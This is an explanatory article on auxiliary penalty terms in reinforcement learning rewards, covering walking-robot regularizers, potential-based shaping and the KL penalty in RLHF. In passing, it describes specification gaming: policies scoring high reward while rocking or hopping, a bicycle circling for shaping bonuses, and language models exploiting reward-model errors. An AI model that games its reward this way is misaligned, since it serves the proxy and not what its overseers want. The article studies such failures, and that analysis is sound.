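# Auxiliary penalty terms in reinforcement learning as encodings of unstated human preferences

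## What is an auxiliary penalty, and what does it add to a task reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it tries an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk and to finish training chatbots. The score rarely measures the task alone. A designer who wants a robot to walk at one metre per second will usually also subtract a little from the score for wasted energy, jerky motion and feet that slide along the floor. Each of these deductions is an auxiliary penalty, which robotics papers more often call a regularizer.

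The policy is the part of the program that chooses actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the robot senses or the text so far. The reward is the number that follows each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less by a discount factor γ just below one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. If two policies have the same expected return, training does not favour either one, however differently they behave.

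### The weighted sum

The task reward is the part of the reward that scores the stated goal, such as following a commanded speed. The usual training reward then has this form:

total reward = task reward − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

Each c measures the amount of something unwanted, and each w is a penalty weight, the number of points deducted per unit of c.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) describe a typical case, a humanoid robot learning to run in simulation. The task reward gives up to 10 points per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching the commanded turning rate. They call the remaining terms in their baseline reward generic regularization. These include penalties for the action rate (the change in the controller's output from one time step to the next), for motor torque and for joints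 that approach their limits. The torque weight is only 0.0001 per unit of squared torque, but if each of the robot's ten leg joints applied 30 newton-metres, the penalty would be 0.9 points per step, or 6% of the maximum task reward.

This weighted-sum form is nearly universal. *HLO-AMP* (2026), on humanoids that walk and handle objects, describes its objective as a weighted sum of a task reward and "standard regularizers". *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only three penalties, on joint acceleration, action rate and sliding feet. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems in which language models write reward code, found that most of the resulting reward functions are weighted sums and that later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

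### What the task reward leaves open

A robot can walk at one metre per second in many ways, and a reward for speed alone does not distinguish between them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that an objective covering one aspect of a situation "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward depends on progress towards the destination but not on the passengers' comfort. The car may well learn to drive with high acceleration and high jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), because neither lowers its reward. The passengers' comfort is an unstated preference, meaning that people want it but it appears in neither the task description nor the task reward.

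*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that a policy can earn a high task reward without behaving the way people expect. Its raters scored simulated robots separately on completion (did the robot do the task?) and naturalness (did it do the task the way the rater expected?). On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned comparable reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. Only two people did the rating, both of them authors, but a larger panel would almost certainly agree that rocking in place is not walking.

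An optimizer will give up any amount of something its reward omits for a small gain in something the reward includes, so its indifference does more harm than leaving ties to chance would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. They derive conditions under which optimizing the incomplete reward ever harder drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

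### The weight as an exchange rate

Take three imaginary gaits. Each has a tracking score, which is the task reward, and an energy use, which is the penalized quantity.

| Gait | Tracking | Energy | Total at weight 0.01 | Total at weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.945 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.949 |
| C | 0.99 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.982 |

With no penalty, A and B tie and C scores highest. C still scores highest at a weight of 0.001, but B does at 0.01. B overtakes C when the weight w passes the point where 0.95 − w = 0.99 − 8w, which is w = 0.04/7, or about 0.0057.

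The penalty breaks the tie between A and B. B tracks just as well as A on a fifth of the energy, so any positive weight gives B the higher score. Between B and C, the result depends on the size of the weight. C improves tracking by 0.04 but uses 7 more units of energy, so B scores higher if the weight is above about 0.0057, and C scores higher if it is below. The weight therefore sets how much tracking accuracy the designer would give up to save one unit of energy.

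The inference from gait to weight is much weaker. Someone who sees only that the robot walks like B can conclude that the weight was above 0.0057, but cannot tell whether it was 0.006 or 0.6. The weight also can't have been above 0.95, because standing still, which scores 0 for tracking and uses no energy, would then beat every gait in the table.

Readers can't interpret a weight without knowing its units. Doubling every term in a reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only the ratios between weights matter. Comparing even these ratios across papers is misleading if the papers define a term differently. Jeon and colleagues give the action-rate penalty a weight of 0.001, while *FORGE* (2026), another humanoid controller, gives it a weight of 1.0, which looks a thousand times as large. But Jeon and colleagues divide the change in output by the time step, 0.01 seconds, before squaring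 it. With the plain squared difference that *FORGE* uses, their weight would be 10.

Knox and colleagues examined how published reward functions for self-driving cars trade crashes against successful trips. They compared three drives: one that crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that arrives safely. For each reward function, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Of the nine reward functions with enough detail to test, seven scored the crash above staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

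Presumably none of these researchers wanted such a car. Every weighted sum implies a rate of exchange between its terms, but the designer may not have chosen that rate deliberately or even know what it is. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Designers also have a practical reason to keep the collision penalty low, because a heavy penalty early in training can teach a car that still drives badly never to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a low weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

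### Terms that leave the best policy alone

Some added terms carry no preference about the final behaviour, because they do not change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form such terms must take. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step from s to the next state s′ the amount

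F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards the learner for reaching more promising states and penalizes it by the same amount, apart from discounting, for leaving them.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a bicycle on a short track to illustrate the problem that a potential solves. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point per round trip forever without reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported this behaviour in a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the start. With a potential, the step back takes away the 3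 points added by the step forward, so the loop earns no bonus.

The proof is short. Add up the shaping terms along any path and each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs. Only the potential at the start survives, provided the end point's potential vanishes or discounting shrinks it away. Every policy's expected return from a state s therefore falls by exactly Φ(s), whatever the policy does, and the ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of addition can make a worse policy come out on top in some environment, unless one assumes more about that environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless as well.)

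An energy penalty can change which policy is best, and the designer needs such a term to choose between gaits A and B. A potential-based term would leave the two gaits tied, because a walking robot returns to roughly the same pose with every stride and the potentials cancel.

Jeon and colleagues compared direct and potential-based forms of the same three terms, for upright posture, body height and leg alignment. The height term had a target of 0.60 metres, and the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct form and 0.639 metres with the potential-based form. Results were also far more sensitive to the weights on the direct terms. When the team raised those weights, the policy satisfied the terms better but performed worse on the baseline reward.

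However, the guarantee covers the best policy, which real training does not reach. Without any of the added terms, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward. Both forms corrected this, although in theory the potential form should have had no effect on it. The team also set γ to 1 inside the shaping terms to keep training stable, which gives up strict invariance.

Hard constraints also differ from penalties in that they allow no trade-offs. If a gait may use at most 4 units of energy, A and C are ruled out whatever their tracking scores. With a penalty, a high enough tracking score can outweigh the extra energy use. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) use a trained network to improve robot designs. They began with a limit on how far a new design could stray from a reference robot, then relaxed it into a penalty. They point out that the search can still go far from the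 reference if the predicted gain is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

### The same structure in language models

For most questions people ask a chatbot, no formula can score the answer, so developers base the score on human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts those judgments. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

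The reward model stands where the task reward stood, but it is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and it makes mistakes. So developers subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single answer the charge is

β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

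where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this last stage, and the full penalty averages the charge over the answers that the trained model writes. The number β is a penalty weight like any other. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was costs about 0.23 points of reward-model score. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward.

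*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes two functions of this term. It keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, and it penalizes the model for raising the probability of answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the penalty rules out that answer no matter how high its score.

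### Two readings of a penalty

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the case for treating penalties as evidence about people. It argues that a designed reward is an observation about what its designer wants rather than the definition of it. Its model assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they had in mind, so a reward is informative about those settings but gives little information about others. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for keeping off the grass. She never mentions lava because there was none where she tested the robot, which does not mean she is happy for it to drive through lava.

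This suggests that auxiliary penalties and their weights encode preferences that the task description leaves out. If so, a table of reward weights is a partial record of what people want from a walking robot or a written answer, and of how much task reward they would give up to get it.

On another reading, many penalties are engineering repairs that keep training stable or make up for a faulty simulator or reward model. *HLO-AMP* deducts 10 points per unit for commands that exceed the range its lower-level controller accepts, which is not something a robot's owner would ask for. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a bad proxy can do without correcting it, and notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models omits it. Other penalties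 could be either preferences or repairs, such as *HLO-AMP*'s penalty of 0.5 on foot slip, the sideways movement of a foot while it is on the ground. Someone who wants a robot to walk neatly would ask for that penalty, and so would an engineer who does not trust the simulator's model of friction.

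## What does each penalty in a walking robot's reward say?

In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to keep walking after one of its leg motors fails. Their reward table for walking has 17 rows. Two rows score how well the robot does its task, with up to 1 point per step for matching the commanded speed and up to 0.5 for matching the commanded turning rate. The other 15 score how the robot moves.

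The table below lists twelve common terms. Each term's formula and weight come from the same paper. Most are from Zhong and colleagues, and the rest are from three other papers. *SLR* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground without a camera. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained three humanoids, two of them versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, to walk in a human style. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid's legs and waist to keep it steady while its arms work.

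In the formulas, τ is the torque (turning force) at a joint, ω is the joint's speed and q is its angle. The action a is the target angle the policy outputs for each joint, and a simpler controller calculates the torque needed to reach it. Σ means a sum over the joints or the feet. Papers usually print penalty weights as negative numbers, but the table omits the minus signs.

| Term | Amount per step | Unit | Weight | Wish behind it |
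|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | Σ τ² | (N m)² | 0.0001 (Zhong and colleagues) | Cool, lightly loaded motors |
| Mechanical power | Σ absolute value of τω | W | 0.00002 (Chen and colleagues) | Battery life |
| Joint acceleration | Σ (change in ω ÷ time step)² | (rad/s²)² | 0.00000025 (Zhong and colleagues) | No jolts |
| Action rate | Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | rad² | 0.01 (Zhong and colleagues) | Steady commands |
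| Second difference of actions | Σ (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)² | rad² | 0.1 (Zhong and colleagues) | No trembling |
| Foot jerk | Σ size of each foot's jerk | m/s³ | 0.001 (Zhang and colleagues) | No stomping |
| Foot slip | Σ (horizontal speed of each foot on the ground)² | (m/s)² | 0.04 (Zhong and colleagues) | Firm footing |
| Foot clearance | Σ (target height − foot height)² | m² | 30 (Zhong and colleagues) | No scuffing or tripping |
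| Air time | Duration of single-leg support, up to 0.4 s | s | 0.15, as a bonus (Niu and colleagues) | Full steps |
| Contact force | Σ (foot force above a limit)² | N² | 4.0, as printed (Zhong and colleagues) | Quiet steps, undamaged legs |
| Body tilt | (sine of the tilt angle)² | none | 2.0 (Niu and colleagues) | A level body |
| Deviation from default pose | Σ absolute value of (q − default q) | rad | 0.02 to 0.5 (Niu and colleagues) | A look people accept |

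The last column combines the teams' stated reasons with inference, and it simplifies those reasons. For example, Zhang and colleagues penalize torque and joint acceleration together to limit motor stress, hardware damage and energy use.

### Torque and power

A torque penalty lowers a robot's score for standing in a deep crouch, but a power penalty does not. Holding the crouch takes a large torque at the knees, while mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed, is zero because the joints aren't moving.

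Designers have reason to care about the crouch because it heats the motors. More torque takes more current, and the heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured this heating on a Unitree Go2, the four-legged model that Zhong and colleagues also used. The hip and thigh motors give off 0.494 watts of heat per squared newton-metre, so a motor that holds 10 newton-metres at a standstill gives off about 49 watts while doing no mechanical work. In a freely swinging leg, by contrast, a joint turning at 15 radians per second with 2 newton-metres of torque delivers 30 watts of mechanical power, but the torque produces only about 2 watts of heat.

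The battery supplies both the heat and the mechanical work, plus about 44 watts that the Go2 draws even when its motors are idle, so neither penalty alone measures battery drain. Chen and colleagues also take the absolute value of each joint's power, which penalizes braking as much as driving, although braking on the Go2 returns energy to the supply.

Saving the battery and protecting the motors are different goals. Battery drain depends on the total power used by all the joints, whereas the Go2 shuts down as soon as any motor reaches about 86 °C. A gait can use little power overall and still overheat one knee. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalized the temperatures that the hottest motors would eventually reach if the robot kept its current gait. They used final temperatures rather than temperatures during training because motors take tens of minutes to warm up and a training episode lasts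 seconds. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises its final temperature by about 20 degrees. Their thermal model predicts the final temperatures from the gait's torques and joint speeds, and the penalty is an average that gives nearly all its weight to the highest ones.

They then walked the real robot at 1 metre per second with 5 kilograms on its back. With a policy trained on ordinary penalties, it overheated after 19 minutes. With the thermal penalty policy, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and drew 142 watts instead of 244. Straighter legs need less torque at the knee, so it also walked upright instead of in a crouch, even though the team had removed the penalty on body height. A preference for less heat can therefore produce an upright posture that seems to have been chosen for its appearance.

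Strengthening the ordinary squared-torque penalty also produced much of this gain. In simulation with the same load, the hottest motor would have settled at 131 °C under the first policy, 80 °C with the stronger torque penalty and 72 °C with the thermal one. The stronger torque weight was 0.0003, the largest at which policies still learned to walk on all the training terrain. The thermal penalty also made the robot follow the commanded speed less accurately on stairs, where errors rose by 18–19%, or 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second.

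### What a torque weight costs

Suppose each of a robot's twelve leg joints applies 10 newton-metres. The squared torques add up to 12 × 10² = 1,200, and a weight of 0.0001 turns them into a penalty of 0.12 points per step. At 20 newton-metres per joint, the sum is 4,800 and the penalty is 0.48. If the tracking reward is at most 1, these penalties equal 12% and 48% of its maximum.

The tracking formula of Zhong and colleagues relates these points to errors in speed. It awards exp(−error² ÷ 0.25²), where the error is in metres per second. A robot loses 0.12 points by missing its commanded speed by 0.09 metres per second, and 0.48 points by missing it by 0.20. It would score higher by walking 0.16 metres per second too slowly if that halved its torques from 20 to 10 newton-metres.

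These are heavy loads for a small robot. On the Go2, 10 newton-metres at each of its twelve joints would produce about 450 watts of heat, allowing for the extra gearing at the knees. That is nearly twice the total power that the hotter of the two policies in the walking test drew from the battery.

Zhong and colleagues multiply every weight by the simulation's time step of 0.005 seconds, but this shrinks the tracking reward as well, so the share in the first case is still 12%.

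Zhang and colleagues penalize the square root of the summed squares of the joint torques, with a weight of 0.0005. For twelve joints at 10 newton-metres each, the penalty is 0.017 points, and doubling the torques doubles it. Without the square root, doubling the torques would quadruple the penalty, and the same weight would give 0.6 points, about 35 times as much. Both formulas favour spreading the load across joints, because they add up squared torques. One joint at 20 newton-metres adds 400 to the sum, while two joints at 10 add 200 together.

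The task reward has the same problem. Chen and colleagues list a tracking constant of 0.25, as do Zhong and colleagues, but only Zhong's team squares it. A speed error of 0.25 metres per second therefore reduces the tracking reward to 78% of its maximum under Chen's formula and 37% under Zhong's.

### Acceleration, action rate and trembling

Joint acceleration measures how the robot moves, while the action rate measures how its commands change. A foot that hits a kerb jolts the joints even if the command stays constant, and a heavy leg may barely respond to a command that changes rapidly. Penalizing both covers physical shocks and jittery commands.

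The usual acceleration weight looks tiny because it multiplies a large number, the squared joint acceleration. With twelve joints each accelerating at 100 radians per second squared, a weight of 0.00000025 gives a penalty of 0.03 points. The same weight appears in the tables of Zhong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Niu and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, and in the settings for five four-legged robots in *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026). The five teams probably inherited it from shared code rather than choosing it independently. Sabatini and colleagues state that they reused existing reward functions without changes.

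The second difference of actions distinguishes steady movement from shaking. Suppose a joint's command rises by 0.1 radians at every step, as in 0, 0.1, 0.2. Each squared change is 0.01, and the second difference is zero. If the command instead flips between 0.05 and −0.05, the action-rate penalty is the same because each squared change is still 0.01, but the squared second difference is 0.04. A designer who wants to allow fast movements and suppress shaking can put most of the weight on the second difference, as Zhong and colleagues do with 0.1 on the second difference and 0.01 on the first. *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) puts more weight on the first difference, with 0.1 on the first and 0.05 on the second.

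Zhong and colleagues call their second-difference term a penalty on "target-position jerk", but the second difference of a position corresponds to acceleration, and jerk would need a third. Zhang and colleagues do penalize jerk, at the feet. If a foot comes down at 0.4 metres per second and stops within one control step of 0.02 seconds, its acceleration jumps by 20 metres per second squared and its jerk is about 1,000 metres per second cubed. At their weight of 0.001, the penalty is 1 point, a fifth of the maximum reward for following the commanded speed, and it is much smaller if the foot lands gently.

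### Why smooth movement looks natural

The idea that natural movement is smooth movement has a precise form in the study of human reaching. When people move a hand between two points on a table, the hand follows a nearly straight path and its speed rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve. Many other paths and speeds would reach the same target. In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed the minimum-jerk model, in which the brain chooses the movement with the least jerk overall. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives the quantity to minimize as

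∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt

where x is the hand's position and the integral runs from the start of the movement to the end.

The solution is a polynomial of the fifth degree, because the integral is smallest when the sixth derivative of position is zero. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, and six conditions fix them: the hand's position, speed and acceleration at the start and at the end. If the hand is at rest at both ends, its position is

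x = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀)(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

where x₀ is the starting point, x₁ is the target and s is the fraction of the time that has passed. The speed peaks halfway, at 1.875 times the average. A hand that travels 30 centimetres in 0.6 seconds averages 0.5 metres per second and peaks at 0.94.

The minimum-jerk model fits a wide range of movements. *Using principles of motor control to analyze performance of human machine interfaces* lists reports of minimum-jerk profiles in reaching, catching, drawing, head movements and chewing. Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, says the model reproduces the straight path and bell-shaped speed profile, but proposes an alternative based on changes in muscle stress to cover movements it does not fit. Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara (2026), in *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters*, study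 another alternative, which minimizes the change in joint torque. *A Vexing Question in Motor Control* discusses the minimum-jerk model alongside a rule that ties the hand's speed to the curvature of its path. Smoothness describes human reaching well, but researchers still disagree about what the brain minimizes, or whether it minimizes any such quantity.

Two differences weaken the analogy with a robot's reward. The model fixes the start, target and duration of the hand's movement, so only the shape of the movement is open. In a robot's reward, only the tracking term makes the robot move, and the smoothest behaviour is to stand still. The model also describes a hand moving freely through the air, whereas a walking foot strikes the ground at every step. The model gives designers a reason to expect smooth leg swings to look natural, but they can't use it to decide how large a jerk penalty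 should be or how a foot should land.

### Slipping, lifting and landing

The foot-slip formulas multiply each foot's horizontal speed by 1 when the foot is touching the ground and by 0 otherwise, so they don't penalize swinging feet. Zhong and colleagues square the speed and Zhang and colleagues do not, so Zhong's formula penalizes small slips much less. If one foot slides at 1 metre per second, the penalty is 4% of the maximum speed reward with Zhong's formula and 5% with Zhang's. At 0.1 metres per second, the penalties are 0.04% and 0.5%.

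A foot-clearance term can encode two different preferences. Zhong and colleagues penalise a foot for being above or below its target height, which favours one particular step height. Zhang and colleagues count only a shortfall, because they want to stop the feet from scuffing the ground, and a higher step does no harm. They use their term only for the Unitree G1, a small humanoid, and give a bonus of up to 3 points for lifting a foot 6 centimetres. Being 3 centimetres too low reduces the bonus by about 60% for a fast-moving foot. The reduction is smaller when the foot should be moving slowly, near lift-off and landing, because it has to be close to the ground then. Chen and colleagues do something similar by multiplying the height error by the foot's horizontal speed.

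Besides rewarding clearance, or how high the feet lift, designers add a bonus for air time, or how long they stay up, because a robot can otherwise follow a speed command with a rapid shuffle. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (Watanabe, Miki and colleagues, 2025), the reward for Sony's robot dog aibo subtracts 0.2 seconds from each foot's time in the air and multiplies the result by 2. A swing of 0.3 seconds therefore adds 0.2 points, and a swing of 0.1 seconds subtracts 0.2. Niu and colleagues give their bonus only when the robot has a command to move and exactly one foot is on the ground, so that it gets no bonus for hopping or for marching on the spot.

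Watanabe and colleagues mainly wanted to make the robot quieter. Owners of aibo complain that its steps are too loud, and the team notes that energy-efficient gaits are not necessarily quieter. A foot of mass m that lands at speed v carries kinetic energy ½mv², and some of that energy becomes sound, so the team penalized the squared speed of the foot at contact. When they applied the full penalty from the start, training either failed to converge or produced a robot that avoided the penalty by standing still. They solved this by starting with a weight of 5 and raising it to 25 once the robot could follow commands.

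In simulation, the average contact speed was 0.123 metres per second, compared with 0.417 for a policy with ordinary penalties. On the real robot, a microphone in aibo's head recorded less noise from the quiet policy than from the ordinary one or either of Sony's own walking controllers, including the one designed to be quiet. These improvements can't all be attributed to the penalty, because the quiet policy could also adjust the stiffness of its joints and sense when its feet touched the ground. The quietest policy coped worst with slopes, while the loudest climbed the steepest slope that any policy managed, 7 degrees.

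*QuietWalk* (2026), which studies humanoids in different footwear, points out that foot speed and acceleration are only indirect measures of impact force, and argues for penalizing an estimate of the force instead. Such a penalty needs a threshold, since the feet must always carry the robot's weight. Niu and colleagues apply theirs when the combined vertical force on the feet exceeds 500 newtons, and the penalty stops increasing once the force is 400 newtons above that threshold.

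The contact-force row in *FT-WBC* shows that reading such tables literally can be misleading. Zhong and colleagues list a weight of positive 4.0 on the square of the force above a limit. That weight would reward the robot for stamping. A foot that exceeded the limit by 10 newtons would earn 400 points, compared with a maximum of 1 for following the commanded speed. The row's stated purpose is to regularize contact forces, so the code that trained the robot almost certainly used a different sign and scale.

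### Posture and appearance

Most robots estimate their tilt from the direction of gravity. If the body is level, gravity points straight down through it, and if the body tilts, part of the unit gravity vector lies in the body's horizontal plane. The squared length of that part equals the squared sine of the tilt angle. With the weight of 2 that Niu and colleagues use, the penalty subtracts 0.06 points for a tilt of 10 degrees and 0.5 for 30 degrees.

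The robot in *FT-WBC* has to pitch forward to pick things up from the floor, so Zhong and colleagues penalize deviation from a commanded tilt instead of from the horizontal. They raise the penalty's weight from 5 to 10 when the arm starts to move. The penalty reflects a preference for keeping the body at the tilt the arm needs.

The default-pose penalty compares each joint with its angle in a neutral stance. Niu and colleagues set its weight at 0.5 for turning the hips or spreading them sideways, 0.2 for the waist and 0.02 for the other leg joints. Turning a hip by 0.3 radians (17 degrees) lowers the reward by 0.15 points, while bending a knee by the same amount lowers it by 0.006. Walking requires bent knees but not splayed hips, so the weights roughly describe a normal stance. The same reward includes a bonus for keeping the knees about 27 centimetres apart, to discourage them from collapsing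 inward. Sabatini and colleagues apply pose penalties to a humanoid's arms and even its fingers, which do little to help it follow a speed command.

Zhang and colleagues argue that familiar step timing and body motion make a robot's behaviour easier for people nearby to anticipate, and so make the robot easier to trust and work with. They also show that such motion is hard to specify by hand. For comparison with their main method, which learns from recordings of people, they trained policies on hand-written terms alone. On the G1, these included penalties on torque, joint acceleration, foot acceleration, foot jerk, slip, tilt, pose and twisted or slanted feet, along with bonuses for air time and clearance. On Atlas, the hand-written reward produced a capable walker, but its gait lacked the straightened knee and pronounced heel-to-toe roll of the policy trained on human motion. The team made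 this comparison by eye. Sabatini and colleagues similarly report that some of their G1 policies earned high rewards without moving naturally.

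## What happens when the penalties are removed or reduced to a few?

Simple rewards can teach a simulated body to run, but often with a gait that people would not choose. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained a two-legged walker that moves only in a plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid on simulated obstacle courses. The reward was mostly forward speed. The bodies learned to jump over gaps and climb or jump over hurdles without any bonus for those skills. But the humanoid was prone to what the team called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". It has 28 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), so it can earn the same reward in many ways. Repeated training runs with the same settings produced different gaits, sometimes with no difference in the humanoid's score.

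Even this simple reward contained penalties. At each step the humanoid earned

min(v, 4) + 0.02 − 0.005(v² + s²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖²

where v is its forward speed in metres per second, s is its sideways speed, y is its distance from the centre of the track and ‖u‖² is the sum of its squared torque commands. The other two bodies also earned a bonus for keeping the torso upright. The humanoid had no such bonus, although an attempt ended if its head came too low, which in one version meant less than 1.1 metres above the ground. Its odd gaits may therefore owe something to the missing posture term as well as to its many joints.

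### The same robot with three rewards

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) compared rewards more directly in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, to follow speed commands under three different rewards. The first scored only the task. The second added 13 hand-written style terms from Nikita Rudin and colleagues (2021). The third replaced those terms with a learned style reward, using a second network to score how closely the robot's movements resembled 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd.

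The table gives the speed each policy reached in simulation and its cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy to cover the same distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, task only | Speed, hand-written | Speed, learned | Cost, task only | Cost, hand-written | Cost, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
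| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

All three policies came within about 0.1 metres per second of the commanded speed. The task-only policy was the most accurate at three of the four speeds, so someone choosing by task reward alone would probably have picked it. But it moved by vibrating its legs at high speed and striking the ground hard with its feet, and its cost of transport was four to nine times that of the policy with hand-written terms.

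The robot and the commands stay the same and task performance barely changes, so almost everything that differs between the policies is something the task reward does not score. For a 12-kilogram robot, the task-only figures correspond to about 690 watts of mechanical power at the lowest speed and 980 watts at the highest. Speed rose almost fourfold but power rose by only about 40%, which suggests that most of the power went into the vibration rather than travel. With the hand-written terms, the robot needed about 74 watts at the lowest speed and 277 at the highest.

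The energy saving was a side effect, since none of the 13 hand-written terms measures energy or power. The terms cover torque, joint acceleration, changes in action, body tilt, collisions, contact forces and similar quantities. Escontrela and colleagues note that most of them exist to penalize behaviour that an incomplete reward had produced.

However, not all of that saving reflects a human preference. The vibrating gait depended on errors in the simulator's physics, and the team considered it too violent to try on the real robot, where it might not have followed the commands at all. The style terms therefore kept the policy away from the simulator's errors as well as from waste and damage, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

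The learned reward cut the cost of transport by a further 21–32%. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot learned efficient habits that evolution had given the dog. The robot also ran slower than commanded at every speed, perhaps because the style reward was weighted 0.65 and the task reward only 0.35.

### One energy term in place of many

If most style terms reduce wasted effort, a single energy penalty might replace them. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested this idea on the same model of robot. For a target speed v*, their reward per step was

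20v* − 20|v − v*| − s² − ω² − 0.04P

where v is forward speed, s is sideways speed, ω is turning rate and P is mechanical power in watts, added up over the 12 motors. The first term is a bonus for staying up.

The weights penalize 50 watts of power as much as a speed error of 0.1 metres per second. They also determine when walking scores higher than standing still. A motionless robot loses as much for missing its target as it gains from the bonus, and it uses no mechanical power, so it scores zero. A robot that moves straight ahead at the target speed v* using mechanical power P scores 20v* − 0.04P, which is positive as long as it uses less than 500 joules per metre. In training, the policy first learned to stand still and only later began to move.

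Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, using the same reward weights. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, putting down one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonal pairs of feet landing together. At 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet landing at about the same time, and spent roughly half of each cycle in the air. The real robot used the same gaits. In simulation, walking took 65% less energy per metre than under a conventional controller with a pre-programmed gait, trotting 47% less and bouncing 3% less. The conventional controller did not optimize its leg swings for energy.

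To compare the robot with animals of other sizes, the team used the Froude number, v²/gh, where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Four-legged animals of similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values were 0.059 for walking, 0.316 for trotting and 1.110 for bouncing, and published values for sheep changing gait are 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10. The match is close, but the team chose the three speeds, and three points cannot show where the robot would change gait.

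Fu and colleagues also tracked five quantities that other teams penalize directly: torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size. All five fell during training, although none was in the reward. Some of this is expected, since a foot that slides against friction wastes energy. The fall in torque is less obvious, because a power penalty does not count the torque needed to hold a crouch.

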